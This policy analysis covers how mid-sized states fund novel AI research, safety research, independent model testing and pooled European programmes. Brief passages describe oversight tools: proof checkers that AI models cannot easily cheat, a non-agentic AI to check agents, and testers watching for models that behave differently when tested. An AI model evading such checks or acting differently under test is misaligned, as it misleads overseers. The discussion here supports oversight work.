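Most states that build models use the same methods as the American and Chinese companies, with far fewer chips. A state could instead pay researchers to look for different methods, such as a way to train a good model with a tenth of the compute, or a kind of AI reliable enough to run a power grid. Grants for this work usually cost tens of millions, and a success could change what a small programme can do. But most ambitious research fails, and the country that pays for a discovery may not benefit from it.

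### From a grant to a national advantage

As a simplification, suppose that a model's ability depends on the developer's compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. A programme with a tenth of a leading company's compute could then match the company by using a method ten times as efficient, but only until the company adopted the method too. The programme would then be as far behind as before.

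If efficiency improves between threefold and sixfold a year, as the common estimates suggest, the whole field also makes a tenfold gain every 15 months to just over two years. A group that spends two years on one tenfold improvement may therefore find that the leaders have gained as much from many smaller ones. Its method would still be valuable if developers could combine it with the others, but some methods can only be used in place of others.

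A grant can fail to give a state an advantage in several ways. The researchers may find nothing important. Someone else may make the same discovery first. The researchers may publish a good method, as academics normally do, and a company with more chips may scale it up before anyone at home can. Companies may also hire the researchers, along with their practical knowledge that papers leave out. If a project had a 20% chance of an important discovery and an even chance of avoiding each of the other three problems, it would have a 2.5% chance of giving its funder an advantage. A state would have to fund forty such projects to expect one to give it an advantage.

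Canada's support for neural networks ran into the last two problems. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from governments, funded a group led by Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto when most AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google bought their company the next year. Most of the commercial gains from the method have gone to American companies, but Canada kept strong research groups in Toronto and Montreal, and former University of Toronto students later founded Cohere.

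A German discovery came closer to the hoped-for result. In 2021 researchers in Munich and Heidelberg showed how to generate images in a compressed form, which takes much less compute than working on every pixel. They published the method, and Stability AI, a London company, supplied the compute to train Stable Diffusion, the model that made it famous. Several of the researchers later founded Black Forest Labs in Freiburg, which Leicht counts among the middle powers' valuable concentrations of talent. Because these two examples are well-known successes, they don't show how often such grants succeed.

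### What governments are funding

Four public programmes show the range of what states are trying.

| Programme | Budget | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million | Mid-2024 to the end of 2027 | Mathematical proofs that software and control systems are safe |
| RAISE pilot (EU) | €107 million | From November 2025 | AI for other sciences, and some research into AI itself |
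| SOFAIR and BOLD (UK) | Up to £60 million | Six years from 2026 | New model designs and learning algorithms |
| Next Frontier AI (Germany) | €125 million | 24 months from July 2026 | European companies with new kinds of AI |

Together they cost roughly an eighth of the $3.5 billion that South Korea plans to invest in its frontier project.

In June 2026, UKRI, Britain's public research funder, announced two university laboratories, SOFAIR and BOLD. SOFAIR, led by David Barber at University College London, will look for alternatives to the few model designs that nearly all developers use, and aims for results that run on widely available hardware. BOLD, led by Jakob Foerster at Oxford, will work on learning algorithms, robots and AI that works alongside people. Foerster says that Britain can't win by outspending the largest companies on data and compute.

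According to Capacity, the original plan was for one laboratory with up to £40 million over six years, plus computing time worth tens of millions of pounds. The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026) describes two laboratories sharing £60 million over the same period, so each can expect at most about £5 million a year. That would pay for about two of the ordinary technical staff in Leicht's frontier budget. UKRI has initially promised each laboratory about £8 million, and the rest depends on an assessment in autumn 2026. Both laboratories are too new to have produced much. Their most dependable output may be trained researchers, since £2 million of each budget is for training at least ten doctoral students.

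Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, runs its programme as a knockout competition. According to SPRIND (2026), ten teams from five European countries started work in July. Each gets up to €3 million until February 2027. Up to six will then get another €8 million each, and up to three will get a further €15.5 million. Teams had to propose an approach that promised at least a tenfold improvement on some essential measure, such as data efficiency, energy use or the ability to keep learning. SPRIND excluded incremental improvements to existing designs. One team is training a model on the weights of other neural networks instead of on text or images, in the hope of making language models far more efficient.

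The entry test is demanding for a small team but modest by the field's standards. A team that achieved exactly a tenfold gain in training efficiency by the end of the 24 months might only have kept up with the general trend. It would stand out more if it improved something that the field as a whole isn't improving much, such as the ability to learn continuously from experience.

SPRIND doesn't expect its own money to pay for a frontier developer. The first-stage grant is less than the estimated cost of the single training run behind SK Telecom's A.X K1. SPRIND wants the teams to use the grants to prove their ideas, and then plans to help three winners raise €1 billion each from public and private investors in autumn 2028. It wants European investors to hold majorities in these companies. Since SPRIND takes no shares in return for its grants, it won't have a vote if an American company offers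 to buy one of the winners.

Private investors have already made much larger bets of this kind. SPRIND mentions AMI Labs in Paris, which raised over $1 billion in its first funding round, and two London companies, Ineffable Intelligence ($1.1 billion) and Recursive Superintelligence ($650 million). Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence and wants to train systems that predict how the physical world behaves. The company's first round raised roughly thirty times the maximum a SPRIND team can receive. These investments weaken the claim that only governments will pay for risky departures from the standard method. Governments may still be needed to fund teams without a famous founder and research that nobody can sell.

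The EU's programme, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), spends most of its money on applying AI to other sciences rather than on searching for new AI methods. The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) calls the programme's two aims "science for AI" and "AI in science", and only the first means research into AI itself. Science|Business (2025) lists calls worth €30 million for models in fields such as materials science and climate change, €32 million for laboratory automation, €28 million for research networks in materials, agriculture and the environment, and €30 million for doctoral training. All but the doctoral training apply AI to other sciences, which may well be a good use of public money.

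The European Commission's *Apply AI* describes RAISE, a pilot for fundamental research in which leading institutes would form a distributed "European AI Institute" with joint doctoral students and a five-year research agenda. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the "CERN for AI" proposal, had recommended a central laboratory alongside a wider network. Its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* argues that the laboratory should have its own researchers and a large supply of compute, because the leading companies made their breakthroughs by concentrating both. RAISE includes the network but not the central laboratory.

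RAISE has also moved slowly. In August 2026 it was still in its pilot phase and recruiting an academic advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026). In October, companies including Nvidia, Google DeepMind and Mistral pledged it models, computing time and other help, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Researchers are likely to welcome the help, though some of it comes from companies the EU wants to depend on less. The EU plans to address the shortage of compute itself by building very large data centres called gigafactories, but that plan is stalling, according to Stanciuc's *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (2026).

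Some of the critics who spoke to Science|Business wanted more funding, including Nathan Benaich, a venture capitalist, who said that EU investments in AI were always 10 to 100 times too small. Anna Kreshuk, a machine-learning researcher at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, raised a problem that more money wouldn't solve. EU projects have to define their work in advance, so some that were running in late 2025 still followed plans from before the release of ChatGPT. The EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, wants to let scientists change direction mid-project.

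### How ARIA was overtaken

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has already had to make such a change. Its Safeguarded AI programme started from the idea that powerful AI should control important systems only through a mathematical "gatekeeper". Experts would write a formal model of a system, such as a power grid, and a specification of what must not happen to it. An AI would then propose a way to run the grid and a proof that this meets the specification. A small, trusted program would check the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people would have to trust the checker, the model of the grid and the specification, but not the AI.

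ARIA had set aside £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to adapt machine-learning models to this work. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it cancelled that part of the programme. The programme director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought many of the abilities ARIA was about to pay for would arrive soon "by default". Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that the money went into tools for writing and checking proofs.

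ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for uses in physical systems and moved its focus to cybersecurity. It had originally assumed that companies might not release dangerous models openly, but acknowledges in *Safeguarded AI* that events have disproved this. The results so far are early. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that several of the theoretical projects had closed by autumn 2026 and others were still running.

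ARIA lost little by being overtaken, because it stopped before it had spent the money. A fixed grant might have paid for several more years of work that commercial models were about to make redundant. ARIA's choice of what to keep also illustrates why a state that expects the leading companies to keep improving their models gets more from research that complements those models than from research that tries to replace them. A proof checker becomes more valuable as frontier models improve, because they can write more proofs for it to check, whereas a specialised public model has to compete with them and loses value.

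### Learning from other countries' research

The usual economic argument for public research holds even if a country shares its discoveries. Research has spillovers, meaning benefits for people who didn't pay for it. Companies ignore these benefits when deciding how much to invest, so they do less research than would be good for society, and governments pay for some of the rest. But most of the people who benefit from a small country's research live elsewhere, so from a purely national point of view, it might seem better to let other countries pay and then read their papers.

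The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal explained in 1989 why this may not work. They argued that research has two products, new knowledge and the ability to use other people's. In their model, a company's stock of useful knowledge is

*z* = *M* + *γ*(*θS* + *T*)

Here *M* is the company's own research, *S* is its rivals' research, *θ* is the share of the rivals' research that leaks out, and *T* is knowledge from universities and other outside sources. The company can use a fraction *γ* of this outside knowledge, and *γ* grows as the company does more research of its own. In a 1990 paper, Cohen and Levinthal called the ability to use outside knowledge absorptive capacity.

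The same reasoning can apply to a country. Suppose a country produces 1 unit of AI research while the rest of the world produces 99 units that are available to it. If doing its own research raises the share of foreign research it can use from 30% to 40%, it gains 9.9 units from abroad, nearly ten times what its researchers discovered. Smaller countries get a larger share of their return from learning to use research done elsewhere.

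Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory on American manufacturers, but later studies of countries support it. In 1995 David Coe and Elhanan Helpman compared 22 mostly rich economies and found that a country's productivity grew with its trading partners' research as well as its own. In the smaller economies, foreign research often mattered more. Rachel Griffith, Stephen Redding and John Van Reenen studied industries in twelve rich countries and reported in 2004 that those behind the leader caught up faster if they did more research. Both studies mainly use data from the 1970s and 1980s, and neither is about AI. Countries that do more research may also differ in other ways that help them catch up.

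AI may need less absorptive capacity than older technologies in one respect, because a hospital in Lima can use a frontier model through an API without employing anyone who knows how it works. Expertise matters more when a government wants to adapt an open-weight model, judge a supplier's claims or decide whether a national programme is realistic. Expertise can also become less useful over time, because in the model absorptive capacity multiplies the knowledge that spills over from others, and less is spilling over from the leading companies. If *θ* fell to zero, a country could learn only from universities and from developers that still publish.

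Absorptive capacity is also a reason to fund different research from what SPRIND is looking for. A country learns most easily from work close to its own, so to understand frontier models it needs people who train, adapt and examine similar ones. SPRIND excluded incremental work on existing designs because such work won't produce a breakthrough. A sensible research budget would probably fund both kinds but spend more on ordinary work that trains people, because that work is useful even if nobody discovers anything important.

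The people then have to stay, or at least keep in touch. Those who leave are a loss, although some come back with experience of training frontier models that no European university could have given them. SPRIND's finalists include founders who have worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Hugging Face.

### Whether richer companies would get there first

Leicht is sceptical of new methods as a route to the frontier. He calls both AMI Labs and LawZero long shots. LawZero is a nonprofit laboratory in Montreal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025 with about $30 million, mostly from philanthropists. Leicht argues that the two laboratories might not find a new approach, and that any approach they did find might not be competitive at the most important tasks. He also thinks that if a radically better approach exists, a company with abundant compute and talent would probably find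 it.

The leading companies have large advantages in the search for new AI methods. They can try more ideas and test the promising ones in large training runs, whereas a university group may never learn whether its idea works at scale. They also don't need to discover a better method first, because they can reproduce a published one with their own chips and already have the customers.

The usual reply is that companies under commercial pressure neglect some directions. Britain designed its funding around this idea. Its original call for a laboratory sought lines of research that commercial developers weren't pursuing "due to their early stage or high-risk nature", according to C2D3's *Coordinated call*. A company in a close race has good reason to prefer a small but certain improvement this quarter to a possible large one in five years. Hinton's group shows how long a good idea can go without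 much commercial interest.

Companies are more likely to neglect some research directions than others. Those that spend billions of dollars on chips have a strong incentive to look for methods that need fewer of them. They have less reason to develop models that run on a school's existing computers, or mathematical guarantees that few customers ask for. Some ideas are also neglected because experts have examined them and found them unpromising. The billion-dollar funding rounds for AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence suggest that investors will now fund unusual approaches, which would leave fewer good ones for governments to discover.

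The reply explains why a public laboratory might find something first in a direction companies have neglected, but not why a richer company couldn't copy it afterwards. Funders can try to slow copying. In the RAISE pilot for fundamental research, institutes must notify the authorities before they transfer ownership of results or license them exclusively, and the authorities can object for up to four years after the project ends. This might stop an American company from buying a patent, but not from reading the paper or hiring its author. Secrecy would work better, but it would put off many academics and prevent other researchers at home from building on the work.

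Leicht's objection is therefore a good reason not to expect a few cheap grants to make a middle power independent. He accepts that such grants can be a good part of a broad portfolio. At €125 million or less, they don't need a high chance of success to be worthwhile, provided the government doesn't rely on them in its plans for a cut-off. They are also easier to justify when the country that paid for the research isn't harmed if others copy it.

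### Safety research and independent testing

A state loses least from having its AI research copied when that research is about safety. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for British MPs, that technical work in this field typically tries to make AI systems reliable, secure and obedient to instructions. If a publicly funded group in Edinburgh finds a better way to do this and an American company adopts it, everyone in Scotland who uses the company's models benefits. The state doesn't need to keep the method secret or own a frontier model. It also loses less if a richer company publishes a discovery first, because the state can still use it.

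ARIA is counting on companies to copy its work. Ammann says its proof tools will be open-source or permissively licensed by default, and Dalrymple hopes frontier companies will use them to train their models. A proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than ordinary tests, because the proof has to cover every possible case. A decade ago, an American military research programme called HACMS used proofs to secure software for a crewed helicopter, and the verified parts withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Writing such proofs for larger systems took too much human labour, but AI might now solve that problem.

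Training models on such tools would also make them better at mathematical reasoning in general. Safety research and capability research often overlap in this way, so a funder can't assume from a project's title that it will only make AI safer.

The Centre for Future Generations argues that companies spend far too little on safety. It estimates that safety receives about 2% of their research and development spending, compared with 50–90% in some other industries. The comparison depends heavily on what counts as safety, since work that makes a model follow instructions also makes it sell better. The Centre is more persuasive about particular research gaps, such as whether AI systems accurately report their own beliefs and reasoning, and what risks arise when many AI systems interact. A single company has little reason to study the risks from interaction, because they also involve its competitors'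 systems.

LawZero is working on a more radical alternative, an AI that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. If it worked, others could use it to check the actions of ordinary AI agents. Such a checker would be useful even if it never matched the best models at writing software, so LawZero has a better chance of success than Leicht's remark about the frontier suggests. But a checker much weaker than the agent it supervises could miss problems, so its abilities would still have to keep up with the best models to some extent.

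Researchers can do a lot of safety research without permission. They can download an open-weight model, study its internal workings, retrain it and publish what they find. The best open models are close enough to the frontier for developing many methods, but only people with access to the most capable models can check whether a method also works on them.

Independent testing depends even more on access. A country that imports its AI needs to know what the models can do and how they fail from someone other than the developers, who have an interest in favourable answers. The UK's AI Security Institute exists partly to provide this information. Testers need a version of each closed model without the usual safeguards, as the institute had for its comparison with Kimi K3. They also need enough time before release for their findings to matter, compute for long tests, and staff skilled enough to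 notice when a model behaves differently because it is being tested. The staff are the easiest of these for a state to pay for, and a research programme helps to train them.

Only the developer can supply the rest, and it usually does so on its own terms, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's report show. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in the country's law. A legal right of access would help, but a developer could respond by not selling its model in Britain. The EU would be in a stronger position because few companies could afford to give up its market.

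Access can also end for political reasons. As worded, the American directive of June 2026 also applied to foreign governments' testers. A state that pays for a testing institute should negotiate with the US government as well as with the companies, ideally for an exemption that would remain in force under later orders. In return, it could offer the institute's findings, which would also be useful to American officials.

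## Programmes pooled between several countries

South Korean developers told their government that the country's companies would have to pool their efforts to compete at the frontier. Several proposals apply the same reasoning to countries, and in December 2026 seven European governments launched a joint laboratory.

### Why several countries would share the cost

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a companion article to the blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, compares training with writing a book and inference with printing copies. Several countries can split the fixed cost of writing the book, and each then pays only for the copies its own people read.

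If *n* equal members share a programme, each pays this much a year:

*D* ÷ *n* + *c* × *u*

Here *D* is the yearly cost of development, *c* is the yearly cost of serving one user, and *u* is the number of users in the member country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that development costs $12 billion a year and each country has 50 million users. If serving each user costs $40 a year, serving them all costs each country $2 billion a year.

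Joint projects usually cost more in total than national ones, because partners duplicate work and ask for different features. Defence economists often use the rule of thumb that total development cost rises with the square root of the number of partners. The last column applies that rule.

| Members | Each member's share of development | Each member's total cost | Total cost under the square-root rule |
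|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 billion | $14 billion | $14 billion |
| 2 | $6 billion | $8 billion | $10.5 billion |
| 3 | $4 billion | $6 billion | $8.9 billion |
| 6 | $2 billion | $4 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 12 | $1 billion | $3 billion | $5.5 billion |

Most of the saving comes from the first few partners. Expanding a programme from one member to six cuts each country's bill by at least $7 billion. Expanding it from six to twelve saves each country at most about another $1.4 billion, and doubles the number of governments that have to agree.

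A real attempt at the frontier would cost far more. Leicht's $500 billion over four years is $125 billion a year, which is about 5.5% of Canada's GDP but about 0.5% of the combined GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia. If members paid in proportion to GDP, Canada's share would be roughly $11 billion a year.

Sharing the cost also tempts countries to stay out. If the members published their model's weights, a country that had paid nothing could run the model for the cost of inference alone. So anyone designing a joint programme has to decide early who gets the model and on what terms.

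### Four designs

The blueprint is the least specific of four detailed proposals. The others are *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), Leicht's coalition project, and the "modular" pooling that Brookings recommended in September 2026.

| | Abecassis and colleagues | Petropoulos and colleagues | Leicht | Brookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First members | Unnamed "AI bridge powers" | EU and neighbouring states, with partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada | EU, Canada and Australia | Europe, Japan and South Korea |
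| Money | No total; members give cash, compute, data or staff | €30–35 billion over three years | About $500 billion over four years, mostly from treasuries | Several hundred billion dollars over several years |
| Governance | Appointed managers, overseen by member states | A board of member states and two expert boards | A company run by its founders, with a "czar" in each government | Supermajority votes on large allocations |
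| Location | A few core sites | At most five campuses | Offices and data centres in several countries | First project built around Japan's Noetra |
| Access to results | Licences for members, equal or scaled to contributions | Tiers of membership | Full for members, one rung lower for outsiders who pay | In proportion to contributions |

Abecassis and colleagues leave the budget, membership and release policy to the founding states, which might license the models, run them centrally or publish them. They are more definite that the partnership would train a common base model and companies in each country would adapt it. They also argue that members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold the technology from others, whereas a single state has few internal checks on doing so.

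The claim that the partnership could reach the frontier depends on hardware Europe doesn't yet have. It assumes that the EU will have five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but Brookings expects none to operate before about mid-2028.

Petropoulos and colleagues give much more thought to how the research would work. They borrow from ARPA, the American defence research agency, whose programme directors have unusual freedom to choose and stop projects. Directors at the new institution would fund universities and companies across the member states, and in-house teams would do the work that needs secrecy or close daily contact. One expert board would check that the research served the mission of trustworthy AI and the other would advise on scaling up and deploying models, but member states would have the final say.

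They recommend setting up the institution as a Joint Undertaking, a partnership body that the EU can create under its existing treaties. It would receive contributions from governments and companies, and earn money by licensing technology and renting out spare compute. Countries that joined later could start in a lower tier, without access to sensitive technology.

Leicht's project would look like an American AI company with governments as its owners. A small group of founders would run it, and no minister could interfere in technical decisions. Each member would appoint a "project czar" of ministerial rank, whose staff would explain the project to the government and warn the founders before they crossed a political red line. If the company succeeded, the treasuries could sell some of their shares. Member governments and firms with high security needs would be the first customers.

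He leaves Britain, Japan and South Korea out of the founding group because he doubts they would reliably side against Washington, though they could join later. Without them, the coalition would lack Britain's researchers and East Asia's chip industry, so the group that is easiest to hold together also has the weakest technical base.

Brookings wants middle powers to concentrate more narrowly on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals, ports and similar places where regulators may refuse a Chinese system regardless of price. Members would share large training runs, testing, energy investment and selected datasets, but each would keep control of its own applications. They could still run national projects or work with American and Chinese companies, provided they didn't divert shared assets.

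The first joint project would grow out of Noetra, a Japanese initiative with 44 investors that is building models for robots and other machines. Factory owners wouldn't have to hand over their data, because in federated training each site trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the parameters.

The Brookings proposal relies on public purchasing as much as on grants. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. Committing 1% of that to products from the joint programme would create €20 billion a year in orders, which companies could borrow against. For a coalition short of new money, this is the most useful idea in the four designs. However, hospitals and ministries might have to buy worse products than they could get elsewhere, and procurement law limits how far governments can favour particular suppliers.

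Funding is the weak point in all the designs that include a figure. Brookings concedes that the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions, not the hundreds of billions it thinks necessary. It suggests common European bonds, but every member state must agree to changes to the EU's long-term budget. Leicht points out that governments raised sums of this order during the pandemic and the energy crisis. In both cases, though, voters could already see the emergency.

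### The European laboratory

In November 2025 France, Germany and the European Commission announced the European Frontier AI Initiative, a plan for a non-profit laboratory with public and private funding, which was to launch in the first quarter of 2026. The founders aimed to make it the "best funded non-profit Frontier AI initiative in the world", according to Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*. The laboratory would take on risky research that commercial companies neglect, and hand over promising projects once private investors were ready to fund them.

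Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that by January 30 leading researchers backed the plan and it had a launch date in late March. Its early research priorities were reinforcement learning, AI agents, robots and other physical AI, and models of how the world behaves, according to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*.

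The EFAI laboratory launched on 2 December, eight months late, with "Frontier" in its name changed to "Future". Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, lists Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland as the founding states, together with the Commission. The public side contributes computing time. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, initial funding is over €1 billion and work is expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

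The private pledges average €160 million a year. At the €500,000 per person that Juijn and colleagues assumed for their European laboratory, that would pay for 320 people if all of it went on staff. AMI Labs, a Paris start-up, raised more in its first funding round than all five years of the pledges combined.

Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report, gives the computing time as 100 million chip-hours a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, slightly more than the 10,000 newer chips that South Korea plans to buy for its own frontier project. It is enough for serious experiments and for training runs well beyond what most universities can afford, but it is only about 0.4% of the three million chips in Leicht's plan. Leicht had already complained in June that the Commission was watering the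 initiative down.

The laboratory makes more sense as a large programme of foundational research than as an attempt to catch up with American companies. Its members seem to have designed it that way, since it will do open research into new kinds of AI. But anyone can use open results, so the seven states will gain mainly from the people the laboratory trains and attracts.

### Gigafactories and looser alliances

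The EU has put more money into shared computing than into shared research. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion for AI gigafactories, and that December it signed an agreement with the European Investment Bank to help finance them. The call for projects was due to open in January or February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’ reality*. The Commission opened it on 30 July, for seven sites instead of the original five, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

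The EU and national governments offer up to €10 billion between them, and hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Divided among seven sites, the full €30 billion would come to about €4.3 billion each, close to the €4.9 billion that one campus would cost in the plan by Juijn and colleagues. They wanted one institution to use all the campuses. The gigafactories would have similar hardware budgets, but separate consortia will run them and serve many customers, and nobody will be responsible for using them to build a frontier model.

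On 30 November 2026 an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). That period ends between November 2027 and May 2028. By then the new laboratory would have operated for about a year at most, and the first gigafactory would probably still be under construction.

Europe moves faster when the purchase is small and familiar. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, and six countries have ordered LUMI-AI, a €388 million supercomputer that will be housed in Finland. The French state-owned company Bull will build it around chips from the American company AMD (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). Nineteen EU states also plan to put more than €10 billion into industrial AI through a joint scheme (Krempl,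 2026, *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*). At the Paris summit where the seven states launched their laboratory, eight large European companies promised joint AI projects of their own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

Outside the EU's institutions, cooperation is looser. In February 2026, Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance and a joint declaration of intent on AI covering computing, research and talent. A declaration of intent does not require either government to spend money. Companies may have gone further than the governments. European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2026) reported in spring that the Canadian developer Cohere had acquired German AI assets, and Leicht now refers to Cohere and the German developer Aleph Alpha as one organisation. A merger puts researchers from both countries under one management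 without a treaty, though the new company is still far from the frontier.

*As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (McElroy, 2026) linked Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's September visit to Europe to the middle powers' search for a way around American control. In October Chatham House considered coordination led by the United Kingdom. Britain has strong researchers and the best-known public testing institute, but Leicht cites it as an example of a country that Washington could tempt away. Britain could more easily coordinate standards, testing and joint purchases than lead a project that the United States opposed.

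### Hoos and Irgens on the CERN label

Commission officials have described both the gigafactories and their programme of AI for science as "akin to a CERN for AI". Two leaders of Cairne, a European network of AI laboratories, reject the comparison. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, attribute CERN's success to six features:

- a treaty between governments
- independence from companies, from any one state and from the Commission, with public funding only
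- a governing council with a scientific and a political delegate from each member
- large, stable funding that lasts for decades
- one physical site
- scientists who come for a time and take what they learn back home

Data centres in several countries and a set of grant calls have few of these features. The laboratory launched in December comes closer, because it is a laboratory backed by several governments. But it depends heavily on five-year private pledges, so it fails their test on both independence and stability. The proposal by Petropoulos and colleagues would also fail part of the test, since it includes corporate partners and an EU legal form.

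Hoos and Irgens are right that the Commission has used the name loosely, but their own model would take too long to set up to suit AI well. European physicists began calling for a joint laboratory in 1949, and CERN's convention came into force in 1954. A treaty would hold a coalition together better than anything now on offer, but five years of preparation would use up most of the period in which its advocates think it could matter.

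### CERN, Airbus and Galileo

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, resembles a fallback AI programme more closely than CERN or the aircraft maker Airbus does. Advocates of pooling usually cite those two as proof that European countries can do together what none could do alone, and mention Galileo less often.

| | CERN | Airbus | Galileo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cost | About $1.6 billion a year | $18 billion in subsidised finance from 1968 to 2006, by the US government's account | More than €10 billion |
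| From agreement to first result | 4 years (1953 to 1957) | 5 years (1969 to 1974) | 14 years (2002 to 2016) |
| Likeness to an AI programme | Scarce experts share expensive machines | It competed with American companies and used American parts | It replaces a service that Washington could withdraw |
| Main difference | It publishes its results and can wait decades for them | One aircraft design sells for decades | The American service was free and improved slowly |

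CERN's annual budget is much smaller than a frontier AI project's would be. Leicht's plan would cost nearly 80 times as much per year, and the cheaper plan by Petropoulos and colleagues would cost about eight times as much. CERN could also work slowly. Its members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and waited until 2012 for the discovery of the Higgs boson, and no competitor was about to make the machine obsolete.

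The CERN convention also requires the laboratory to make its results public and bars military work. Governments that want frontier AI for defence, or want to keep valuable training methods to themselves, could not accept these conditions. CERN is therefore a good precedent for open AI research or safety research, but a poor one for a laboratory that has to compete.

Airbus had to compete with other manufacturers. France and West Germany agreed in 1969 to build the A300 airliner, and Air France put it into service five years later. Brookings credits Airbus's success to its own balance sheet, clear responsibility for delivering a product, and binding orders from launch customers. It contrasts this with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that produced years of standards work but no competitor to the American cloud companies, because it had little capital and no single party was responsible for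 delivering a product.

The early Airbus A300 also flew with American engines, much as a joint AI programme would run on American chips. The US government fought Airbus's subsidies for decades but allowed the engines to be exported. That is mildly encouraging, but frontier AI, unlike an airliner, can find flaws in other countries' software, so American officials have more reason to treat it as a weapon.

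Airbus took until 2003 to deliver more aircraft than Boeing. It could afford to lose money for so long because an airliner remains on sale for decades, and each sale helps repay the cost of designing it. A frontier model earns money for only months before a better one replaces it.

The EU built Galileo because the American military controls GPS. American officials objected, partly because the planned signals could have interfered with military GPS, and the two sides settled the matter in 2004. The EU had planned to offer services from 2008 and to have private companies pay for most of the satellites. The companies failed to agree on how to divide the work and the risk, so the arrangement collapsed in 2007 and taxpayers paid instead. The first services began in December 2016, at about three times the originally planned cost.

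Galileo now works well, and Europeans no longer depend on a foreign military for navigation. A country can wait for a backup like this if the existing service stays available and changes little in the meantime. AI changes quickly, so a backup that arrived eight years late would be many generations behind.

### Slow agreement, national shares and defection

The delays to the European laboratory and the gigafactories show how long governments take to agree even when little money is at stake. Supermajority voting, which Brookings recommends, stops a single member from blocking decisions after the programme starts, but every member still has to consent to the founding agreement. Starting with a small group of countries would probably do more to reduce delays, and the cost example suggests that the group would lose little by letting others join later.

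Members also want their money back as contracts and jobs. The European Space Agency's rule of geographical return gives companies in each country work roughly in proportion to what their government pays. In 2007 Spain held out against the new plan for Galileo until it had a prospect of hosting a control centre. Brookings expects the same quarrels over AI, about who hosts the computers, whose company leads and whose data everyone shares.

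Giving each country a share of the work harms AI training more than satellite building, because chips that train one model together work best on one site. Leicht would add some host countries for political reasons and accept the drawbacks. It might be better to concentrate training at one or two sites and compensate the other members with inference centres, which work just as well when spread out. Research into training across distant sites may also reduce the problem. The French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol are collaborating on such research, but Abecassis and colleagues still expect concentrated compute to have some advantage.

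Defection is the most dangerous of these problems because the United States can encourage it. Suppose the six members in the earlier example each value the joint programme at $2.8 billion a year on top of the cost of inference. Each pays $2 billion for development, so each gains $0.8 billion. The United States then offers one member guaranteed access to American models and a large data centre, worth $1 billion a year, and that member leaves. The remaining five now pay $2.4 billion each and gain only $0.4 billion, so a smaller offer will persuade the next one to leave. The last four would then each have to pay $3 billion for something worth $2.8 billion, so deals with two of the six countries would be enough to end the programme.

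Britain was a partner in the Airbus A300 until 1969, when its government withdrew. The government preferred to support Rolls-Royce's engine for an American airliner, the Lockheed TriStar, which the company had by then won the contract to supply. The A300 survived because West Germany took on more of the cost. The TriStar engine bankrupted Rolls-Royce in 1971, and Britain joined Airbus as a full partner only in 1979.

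Leicht's remedy is to collect most of the money, staff and infrastructure irrevocably at the beginning. Members would also lose their shares in the company if they left early. In the example, a country that had already paid for four years would give up $2.8 billion a year in benefits to gain $1 billion, so it would stay. If it left anyway, the others wouldn't have to pay more, because its money would already be in the project.

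Brookings prefers to make continued membership attractive. A country that stopped contributing would lose subsidised compute, shared models and its companies' right to bid for public contracts in the other member states. This is easier for parliaments to accept than paying years in advance, but it works only once those benefits are worth having. They won't be in the first years, when a programme is most vulnerable, so prepayment protects it better during that period.

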